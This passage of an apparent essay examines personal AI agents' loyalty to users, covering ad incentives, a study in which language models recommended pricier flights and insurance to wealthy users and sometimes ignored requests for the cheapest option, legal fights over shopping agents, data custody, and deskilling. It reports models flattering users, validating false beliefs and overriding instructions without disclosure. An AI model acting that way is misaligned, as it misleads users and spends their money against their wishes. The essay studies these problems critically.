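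Gwern argues that chatbots are already aligned with their owners, whose incentive is to "farm" users with ads and subscriptions. The owners' advertising policies differ. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, and promised that they would not influence answers. The next month, Anthropic said Claude would stay ad-free. Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, said in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see. Meta said this almost a year before it launched Muse, so it doesn't settle how the company will use what Muse learns.

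A company that cares only about money gains by steering its user towards a seller when

$$k > dV,$$

where $k$ is what the seller pays, $d$ is the chance that she notices and leaves, and $V$ is what the company expects to earn by keeping her. A user who would otherwise pay \$20 a month for two more years is worth \$480 in revenue. If a hotel pays \$15 for a booking, steering her there is profitable unless the chance that she notices and leaves is above about 3%. A user who sees only the finished booking will rarely notice.

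### What thirteen models did with a user's wealth

An agent can also steer its user when nobody is paying for the steering. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials in which 13 language models chose flights, health insurance or computer science PhD programmes for invented users. Each model searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The flights all went from Denver to Chicago and cost between \$91 and \$883.

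There were 32 users, all called Alex. They covered every combination of five attributes, each with two levels: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The models could look these up in a profile or infer them from ten emails. In one email about a tax return, the wealthy Alex had capital gains of \$847,000 and the poor one had wages of \$31,400. The requests themselves were the same for everyone. The researchers then measured the gap

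$$\Delta = \bar{P}_{\text{wealthy}} - \bar{P}_{\text{poor}},$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average price of the recommended options.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every kind of purchase for which they gave reliable results. The table shows the gap for five of the models tested:

| Model | Flights | Flights, finances hidden | Insurance per month | Insurance per month, job hidden |
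|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | \$198 | \$4 | \$284 | \$317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | \$177 | \$17 | \$217 | \$246 |
| GPT-5 | \$107 | −\$11 | \$191 | \$210 |
| GPT-5.5 | \$92 | −\$1 | \$122 | \$171 |
| GPT-5-nano | \$13 | −\$2 | \$56 | \$77 |

More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, with an insurance gap of about \$3,400 a year. GPT-5-nano, one of the smallest models, looked up users' finances in 87% of trials but hardly used them when choosing flights, so a model can have information that its user is rich without spending more of her money.

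The gap came mostly from more expensive recommendations for wealthy users. Compared with recommendations made without any personal data, recommended flights cost \$85 more for wealthy users and \$51 less for poor ones. Recommended insurance cost \$172 more for wealthy users and \$14 less for poor ones.

### Better seats or a broken instruction

Some of this may be good service. A wealthy traveller who asks only for "a flight" may well prefer a direct one in a better cabin, and a student with little money may be glad to hear about fully funded programmes. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether such recommendations left anyone worse off. But the agents had almost no information about these users' tastes. They had evidence that Alex was rich but not that Alex liked business class, and some people are rich partly because they choose cheaper options like the \$91 ticket.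 The agents were applying a stereotype, as digital twins often do.

When the user asks for the cheapest flight, however, the list should be much the same whether she is rich or poor, even though a list of five flights must include some that aren't the cheapest. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead recommended flights averaging \$336 to wealthy users and \$128 to poor ones. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, so a user who relied on the recommendation would not have known that she was paying for comfort she hadn't asked for.

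It is less clear how often this happens than the paper's conclusion suggests. Priyanshu and colleagues write that agents override users' preferences "in most cases", but for the same request GPT-5 had a gap of only \$21 and Claude Opus 4.8 one of \$20. Opus therefore mostly obeyed an explicit instruction and steered mainly when the user had left the choice open. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model by now. Overriding an explicit instruction is serious where it occurs, but the evidence for it is much narrower than the evidence for steering in general.

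When users asked for a flight under \$200 instead of the cheapest one, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that a model interprets "cheapest" as cheap for someone like this user, but can't reinterpret \$200 that way. For such requests, developers could avoid the problem by having ordinary software sort the flights by price.

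The users and their emails were invented, the two levels of wealth were far apart, and each model answered a single request. The amounts could be smaller for real people, most of whom are neither poor nor rich. Still, knowledge of the user was enough to turn the agent's choices against her request. No seller paid for the recommendations, no attacker tampered with the emails, and the developers' instructions were neutral. Models from different companies also tended to steer the same users towards expensive options, perhaps because they all learned from text in which salespeople offer rich customers more expensive things.

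### Why hiding data did not help

Many products let users withhold particular kinds of data, so the researchers blocked the five attributes one at a time. Hiding the user's job widened the insurance gap by 12% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for GPT-5.5. Hiding the user's health, life events or neighbourhood usually left the gap about the same or widened it.

The reason may be how the researchers built their users. The 32 users covered every combination of five attributes, so half of the wealthy ones had low-paid jobs, which made them look less wealthy. Suppose an agent estimates what a user can afford by weighting all five attributes equally, so that her finances count for a fifth of the estimate. If she hides her job, her finances count for a quarter, and the gap between the agent's estimates for rich and poor users grows by 25%.

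Hiding finances almost closed the gap, but this is partly a result of how the experiment was designed. The wealthy and poor groups had exactly the same mixture of jobs, neighbourhoods and everything else, so once finances were hidden, an agent had no way to treat the groups differently. Real people with more money usually have better-paid jobs and live in more expensive areas. An agent that can't see a user's bank balance could still estimate it from her postcode, and this experiment can't show how much that would matter.

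Limiting how many emails the agent could read didn't reliably help either. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap rose from \$59 with all ten emails available to \$248 when it could open only two. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and with a limit of two it opened both financial emails in 97% of trials. When the models saw only subject lines, which were identical for rich and poor users, they showed no measurable gap.

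A better rule would limit what the agent may use each fact for. A user's tax return is relevant when she asks for help with her taxes, but not when she asks for the cheapest flight. Developers can enforce this by giving the part of the agent that searches for flights only her dates, airports and price limit.

### Making disloyalty unprofitable

Subscriptions are the simplest remedy for a company's conflict of interest. They raise $V$, because the company loses a user's monthly payment if she leaves. But a company can collect both subscriptions and commissions, and a subscription also gives it a reason to keep her subscribed whether or not the agent is good for her. Wheeler and colleagues cite research finding that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more likely to flatter, particularly with vulnerable users. Someone who enjoys talking to her agent may renew for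 years while it agrees with her bad decisions.

Lawyers and trustees face similar temptations, so the law imposes a duty of loyalty on them. A trustee who takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over even if the beneficiary lost nothing. The same rule would suit personal agents well, because a user who can't see the alternatives can rarely prove a loss. In the formula, the rule reduces $k$ to zero whenever someone discovers the payment.

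The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding people's data should owe them a duty of loyalty, as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that depends on advertising can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. The objection is strong for a company like Meta and weaker for one that earns its money only from users. Most American states avoid the same conflict in law firms by barring non-lawyers from owning them. A comparable rule for agents would stop shops and advertising companies from offering them, which would remove several of the largest suppliers.

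A ban on secret profits would have done nothing about the wealth steering, since there were no profits to hand over. The duty human agents already have to follow their principal's lawful instructions would be more useful here. It would cover the user who asked for the cheapest flight, but not the one who just asked for a flight, unless the law also required the agent to tell her that it had used her wealth to choose.

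Either duty needs somebody to detect violations, and a user who sees only her own results is badly placed to do so. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people rated their deals as equally fair whether they had the stronger or the weaker agent. An auditor can use matched users, as Priyanshu and colleagues did. They paired each wealthy Alex with a poor one who was the same in the other four ways, which gave 16 pairs. If wealth made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance that the wealthy user got the more expensive recommendations in all 16 would be

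$$0.5^{16} = \frac{1}{65{,}536}.$$

An auditor can do this without access to the model's weights or knowing the company's motives. To detect a paid preference for a hotel chain, the auditor could use the same method and change which chain offers the best room. Stocker and Lehr argue that regulation will depend on being able to measure misalignment. However, a company could recognise test accounts and treat them better, so auditors would also need some real users to volunteer their records. A user can run a rough version of the test herself by making the same request several times with her personal data switched off and comparing the prices.

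Detecting disloyalty does a user little good if she has to teach a new agent from the beginning. A portable profile would make switching easier. European data protection law already gives people a right to a copy of the data they have provided, in a form that other software can read, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from that data. For a personal agent, those inferences may be the most valuable part. Portability also gives a second company everything it needs to steer the user, so she would want the first to delete its copy.

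Regular audits deserve priority among these remedies. Only they would detect both paid and unpaid steering, and they make duties and subscriptions work much better.

### Whether the agent may enter the shop

A loyal agent can't find its user the best price if shops block it. The main American case began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of an AI browser called Comet. Comet's assistant could log into a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity in advance that it wouldn't authorise this, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would let Amazon block them. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*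 (2026).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on August 4. It reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). On September 10 it left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

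The ruling depends on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. Only the browser on the customer's computer contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop directly from its maker's servers. OpenAI's dots work on cloud computers, so they may have less protection than an agent on the user's laptop.

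The court also didn't create a right to use an agent on a shopping site. It said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that by the time of the March ruling, those terms required agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Under those terms, even an agent that identified itself couldn't log in and order anything. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that won an appeal under the same hacking law over collecting data from LinkedIn, then lost on its contract with LinkedIn and accepted a \$500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

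If a user counts as the one visiting a website when her agent does, she may also be the one who breaks the site's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this problem in comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He worries that ordinary people could incur serious legal liability by failing to check every website's terms. He also thinks that a site owner's clearly stated wishes deserve some weight, and he sees no easy answer.

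Amazon has since relied on those terms. It began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too. So the maker of an agent that enters Amazon's site for a user may not be committing a hacking offence, but Amazon may still block the agent, and the district court has yet to decide the contract claims.

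Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weak for an agent that shops for one account holder, because that agent is more like an assistant sent with a list. Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself is more reasonable, since a shop needs to distinguish customers' agents from attackers. But if shops block agents that identify themselves, honest agents are the first to lose access. Agents may then need a shop's permission, and the shop could demand in return that they show its sponsored products. A law could require agents to identify themselves and forbid shops from excluding them merely for being agents, while still letting shops limit traffic and set security requirements.

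### Who holds the data

A personal agent's memory would be valuable to almost anyone who deals with its user. In the earlier example, six questions were enough to find out, to within \$10, what a traveller would pay to avoid a layover. An airline that knew this figure could charge her that amount. Who could obtain the data depends on where it is stored.

| Where the agent runs | Who can normally read its memory | What remains exposed |
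|---|---|---|
| The company's ordinary servers | The company | Everything, to hackers, courts and changes of company policy |
| Attested, encrypted servers | Only approved software, while it runs | Flaws in the software or chip, and the time and volume of use |
| The user's own machine | The user | Everything, to thieves and malware, plus whatever the agent sends out |

On ordinary servers, encryption protects data while it is stored or travelling, but the company holds the keys and the model has to process the text unencrypted. American law protects such records less than papers kept at home. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in cases about bank records (1976) and dialled phone numbers (1979), people generally lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give a company, so the government may not need a warrant to get it.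 The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a long record of a phone's movements. An agent's memory reveals at least as much and also contains private messages, so the argument for requiring a warrant is strong. Even with that requirement, a court could still order the company to hand over any memory it can read.

Private lawsuits can reach the data too. In 2025 a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs for several months, including chats deleted by users who had no part in the dispute.

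Attested servers are designed so that even the company running them can't read the data they process. A chip in the server calculates a fingerprint of the server's software and signs it with a key built into the chip. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software whose code outsiders have inspected. If the fingerprints match, the device encrypts the data so that only this software can open it. Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024.

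This protects the user from curious employees and from many court orders, because the company has nothing readable to hand over. But the protection depends on the chip being secure. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than \$1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which is hard for a stranger to get but easy for the company that runs it. Attestation also shows only which software is running, so the approved software could still favour a hotel chain while keeping the user's data private.

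Gwern wants the agent's interface and logs on the user's own machine. Police usually need a warrant to search that machine, and the user will usually know if they take it. But the user has to keep the machine secure herself, and her logs, backups and any weights trained on her emails would be worth stealing. Gwern expects attackers to have models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and concludes that a startup would probably be better than a community of volunteers at building a secure agent. The user would then again depend on a company that can change the software with its next update.

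Running the model at home is also expensive. Gwern's planned prototype could need up to 50 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, and training it would take far more. Many people who run OpenClaw on their own computers therefore rent a model from a large company, which receives whatever the agent puts in the context window. Comet has the same weakness because it sends screenshots of her shopping to Perplexity.

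Meta says that Muse can use its users' passwords and payment details without seeing them, because they are kept in secure storage. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store Amazon customers' credentials. Both could be right, because Meta could store credentials without showing them to the agent. This design should stop a hidden instruction from making the agent reveal a password, but the agent can still spend money once it is logged in. A thief who broke into the storage could also take many people's passwords at once.

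For now, the most practical arrangement is probably to keep the log and profile on the user's machine, where a small model selects the information each task requires and sends only that to a stronger model in the cloud. When the user looks for a flight, the company that runs the stronger model would still learn where she is going, but it wouldn't receive her tax return.

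## Judging whether the user is amplified or replaced

A loyal agent can still replace its user if it leaves her little of her own work or thinking to do. Work is easier to measure than thinking, and Gwern sets the target of a guardian angel making its user a hundred times as productive.

### What a hundredfold gain leaves to the user

Suppose a user must do a share $h$ of a job herself, and her agent does the rest $k$ times as fast as she would. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

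$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}.$$

If she keeps a tenth of the work and the agent does the rest ten times as fast, she finishes the job only 5.3 times as fast. However fast the agent gets, the speed-up can't exceed $1/h$, where $h$ is the share of the work she keeps, which here gives the tenfold limit mentioned earlier. A hundredfold speed-up therefore leaves her at most 1% of the work, or at most one hour of a job that used to take her 100.

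The formula describes one job at a time. An agent can draft tomorrow's report while its user reads today's, so over many jobs the agent's speed matters less and her own time limits how many get done.

Gwern now finishes less than one good piece a month, so Gwern's plan for meeting the target in writing is three essays a day, at 160 minutes each. The agent would write essentially all of each essay. The gain per hour depends on how long an essay takes now. If one takes 40 hours, each hour of Gwern's attention would produce 15 times as much. The rest of the increase would come from spending eight hours a day, every day, on essays.

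Gwern complains that when a chatbot does all the writing, it is unclear why the writer needs to be involved at all. The same question applies to an agent that turns one sentence into a finished essay. Gwern answers that the user decides what is worth doing and judges the result. That is a kind of authorship, like an architect's. But Gwern's sample prompt, "Why pay toilets are not a public good", already contains the conclusion. A user who spends 160 minutes approving an argument for that conclusion is less likely to discover that it is wrong than a writer who spends weeks on the subject. Giving the agent a question instead would help.

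### Complements and substitutes

A tool complements a worker if it makes her work more valuable, and substitutes for her if an employer can use it instead. Gwern predicts that employers will remove human reviewers as soon as they can. If so, AI tools are complements only for now. Gwern adds that the combustion engine made its big profits by replacing horses.

For now, the best evidence on the other side comes from programmers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

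| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. If writing code had become 17 times as fast but releases rose only 1.3-fold, Amdahl's law would imply that about three-quarters of the work of releasing software is something other than writing code. This estimate is rough because a developer can produce longer code without saving time.

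Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces had grown, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. Gwern's three essays a day might likewise not increase total reading, since readers would have no more time than before. Gwern accepts that nobody would read them all, but hopes each reader would be more likely to find one worth reading.

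Demirer and colleagues summarise the bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity of 0 would mean that the two work only in fixed proportions, and a very high one that either could easily replace the other. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose AI output $X$ and human effort $H$ count equally at one stage of production:

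$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If both start at 1, doubling $X$ raises the stage's output $Y$ by 21%. Making $X$ infinite raises it by only 26%, because the people at that stage can't do any more. On these figures, human effort is very valuable.

But the estimate describes a process in which people still do the later stages. In June 2025, the technology chief of one software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers over 28 months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is a smaller, 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month.

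The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise. Still, He and colleagues point out that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplished.

The company handled the extra volume largely by automating review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company was starting to automate the stage that made people necessary, as Gwern predicts. But it hadn't removed the reviewers, and each handled twice as many pull requests as before.

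Someone with a personal agent is both employer and worker in her own affairs. If she is the bottleneck, she can get more done by removing herself, so she can be replaced without anyone else deciding to replace her. She should therefore count the results she cares about. An agent that sends her friends five times as many messages hasn't amplified her if she doesn't see those friends more often.

### The Whispering Earring

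Even an agent that gets its user excellent results may leave her worse off. Scott Alexander (2012) made this case in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a short story about a magic earring that whispers advice. It first tells every wearer that she would be better off without it. If she keeps it on, it advises her on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements. The advice is always better than what she would have thought of alone. None of the 274 recorded wearers ever regretted following it, and most became rich and well loved. Priests preparing their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, which handles deliberate thought, had wasted away.

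The story doesn't mention AI, but a commenter on Gwern's proposal said that guardian angels are whispering earrings. In the story, each piece of advice is better than the wearer's own judgement, so following it is sensible every time. But a wearer who always follows it stops making decisions and eventually loses the ability to. If that is a loss, she can suffer it without ever making a bad decision, and we can't detect it from her satisfaction.

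Gwern proposes to judge a guardian angel by measures such as how often its user endorses its output, how much she edits its drafts, and how much she regrets its choices. The earring would get a perfect score on all of these, so they would not reveal that an agent was replacing its user.

One of Alexander's first readers asked why it matters who is living such a good life, as long as someone is. Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and lived the same life better.

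The LessWrong essay *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* defends the earring more thoroughly. It argues that because wearers keep their goals, families and tastes after losing their neocortex, the earring must be storing whatever made them who they were. On this reading, the earring is more like an artificial limb, or a copy of the mind on better hardware, than a parasite. The author takes stimulants for ADHD, sees them as removing obstacles to existing goals, and argues that the earring does the same. The earring's opening warning then looks like a request for informed consent. A commenter replied that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the chess program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess.

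The defence depends on the earring containing the whole person, and the digital twin studies showed that no personal agent comes close to that. A company can also withdraw an agent or raise its price, which could leave a user who can no longer run her own life without the agent she relies on. The comparison with stimulants suits narrower help. Someone who always means to pay her bills but never gets round to it loses nothing she values when an agent pays them.

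Another LessWrong commenter objected that even an agent perfectly aligned with its user's goals invites interpassivity, which means letting something else have an experience in one's place. The commenter took the idea from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. A person who records films and never watches them may feel almost as if she had seen them. Similarly, a user's agent could read the novel a friend recommended to her and send him some thoughts about it. He would be pleased, and she would feel she had kept up the friendship even though she hadn't read the book.

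This objection doesn't apply to an agent that claims refunds, because there is no experience to miss. It matters when taking part is the point. One of Alexander's readers addressed such cases by suggesting that if someone's goal is to solve a Sudoku herself, giving her the answer doesn't achieve it. An agent should therefore record which things its user wants done and which she wants to do herself.

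### Losing influence as a society

Choices that suit each user could still add up to a loss for everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence economies, cultures and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need their labour. A government funded by income tax has to keep its workers reasonably productive, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less.

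If AI systems replace human labour, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. Their deliberate influence weakens too, because people with smaller incomes have less to spend and strikes no longer hurt anyone. A loss in one area also spreads to others. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against rules that would protect them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say over the direction of the economy. In the worse version, they can't afford land, energy or food.

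Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depended on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up so far. It seems more doubtful that people would lose political power once their labour was no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. But pensioners live in countries that still need other people to work, pay tax and serve in the army, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody were needed.

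As a possible remedy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with faster competitors. Such agents would help people use the influence they have, for example by voting on proposals that people would otherwise ignore. They wouldn't replace the influence that comes from being needed. A skilled negotiator can get a worker a better wage only if the employer needs her work, and an agent that copies her perfectly has nothing more to withhold than she does.

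### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions, including those others take for her, don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself. One Claude model screened the conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the remaining ones from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

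The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Claude usually validated what the user already believed rather than inventing falsehoods. In some conversations it answered claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, with instructions about when to send them. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

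The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages Claude drafted later wrote that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never mention it to Claude.

The rates are low, but a personal agent talks to its user far more often than a chatbot does. At ten conversations a day, a rate of one severe case in 1,300 conversations comes to nearly three a year for the average user. The cases probably cluster, so most users would have none and a few would have many.

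User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs also gave higher ratings than average. Ratings were below average only when users had acted against their values or judgement, which they often said they regretted.

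Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would discourage such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each and picked the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A company that trains an agent on users' approval or on a standard preference model therefore shouldn't expect that training to remove the problem.

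The study covers one company's product, examines each conversation separately and uses Claude models to judge Claude. Potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

### Flattery and lost skill

Experiments can show what flattery causes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering model or one that didn't flatter. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing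 to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

A personal agent has more opportunity than a chatbot to side with its user, and an emulation could do so without any intention to please her. If it has learned her side of every quarrel from her emails, it will reproduce that side.

The clearest experiment on skill tested students after taking the AI away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students with no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice than students with no AI, and about as well as them on the exam.

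Adults who are learning something new can lose out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster at the tasks, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than people who had it write the code.

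Experts who use AI may lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

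Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on it. Their example of a harmless loss is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS. By that standard, a user can safely forget how to compare air fares, but not how to work out whether she owes a friend an apology, because her agent can't supply that ability.

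### Amplified faults

A faithful agent strengthens whatever tendencies its user has. Suppose a man begins to suspect that his neighbours are spying on him. An agent that emulates him would act on the same suspicion, searching for evidence at night and drafting letters to the police. It would also score well on a test of fidelity, because he would have done all of this himself if he'd had the time.

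A user might take the agent's agreement as a second opinion. If the user and an adviser are each wrong about one question in ten, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about only one in 100, so the adviser would catch nine in ten of the user's mistakes. An agent that perfectly copies the user makes the same mistakes, so it catches none, and its agreement makes the user more confident in all of them.

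Amdahl's law also applies to harm, as with the man whose agent sends his council a thousand rude letters. If an agent cuts a compulsive shopper's share of the work to 1%, she could buy a hundred times as much, without the pauses in which she might have changed her mind.

Gwern's proposal gives the agent itself no way to handle a user's harmful goals, because it treats the user's ethics as the user's own business. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations with malicious users from their study because they think a model should not empower harmful goals. They also say that immediate safety should come before empowerment when someone is in an acute crisis. Both exceptions seem right to me, though each lets someone other than the user decide when it applies.

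### An agent that argues back

The obvious remedy is an agent that disagrees with its user when she is wrong. Gwern's principle of mental sovereignty permits any challenge she has asked for. One LessWrong commenter told a language model where criticism would be useful and found that it flattered much less, but doubted that most people know themselves well enough to write such a list.

An agent can correct a user's facts without replacing the user's values. The man who suspects his neighbours cares about his safety, and he needs accurate beliefs to protect it. An agent that points out that his router fails every Tuesday because of scheduled maintenance is helping him pursue something he already values. An agent that tells a woman her partner is "toxic" and that she must leave has substituted its own values for hers, a pattern Sharma and colleagues found repeatedly. It could instead ask what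 she expects from a partner and remind her what she has said about it before.

So a reasonable default is for the agent to challenge factual claims unasked, and to challenge its user's values only if she has invited it to. Some statements mix the two. "He doesn't respect me" is partly a claim about someone else's thoughts and partly a judgement about how people should behave. Other people's thoughts were the most common subject of distorted beliefs in the Claude study. For claims like this, the agent can say what it doesn't know, such as what the other person thinks.

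The challenge should also come from a separate model with different training, and the user needs some control over it. She shouldn't be able to silence it instantly, because she would do so when she most needs it, but if she could never silence it, the model would become her supervisor. A day's delay before silencing takes effect is a fair compromise, as it was for the bettor's limit.

Companies have little reason to build agents that disagree with their users. People in both the Claude data and the flattery experiments preferred the answers that served them worse, so a company that tunes its agent for ratings will tend to remove disagreement. Asking users to rate the answers again a few days later, as Forethought suggests, would be better, but it fails when a user still believes what the agent confirmed.

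### Signs to look for

Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question. No single measure is enough to tell them apart, but a user or an outside evaluator can check several things, preferably against a record from before the user had the agent.

**Who starts new goals.** The agent's log can record whether each project began with the user, with someone else or with a suggestion from the agent. If the user started most of her projects in January but few in June, the agent may be choosing how she spends her life, even if she approved every suggestion. A fall in her share isn't proof, because the agent may have noticed more useful errands, so it's better to look at the larger projects. The oversight index that Wu and colleagues propose doesn't measure who starts projects.

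**How often she overrules the agent.** A low rate can mean that the agent is excellent or that she has stopped paying attention. To tell which, the evaluator also needs the agent's error rate $e$, which comes from decisions she makes before seeing its proposal. If she overrules a share $o$ of its other proposals, and nearly always for good reason, she catches roughly

$$r = \frac{o}{e}$$

of its mistakes. If the agent differs from her on 5% of decisions and she overrules it on 0.5%, she is catching about one mistake in ten. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some proposals will have given her a good reason to change her mind.

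**Whether the user can give reasons unaided.** An evaluator could pick ten decisions that the agent made for the user last month and ask her to explain them without consulting it. Her explanations alone would be weak evidence, because people readily justify choices they never made, as the experiment with swapped photographs showed. The evaluator should therefore list a few of the decisions with the wrong outcome and see whether she notices. The same test would also work for Gwern's essays. An author who can defend an essay against a hostile questioner, and notice when someone has reversed a paragraph's meaning, has a strong claim to it regardless of who wrote the sentences.

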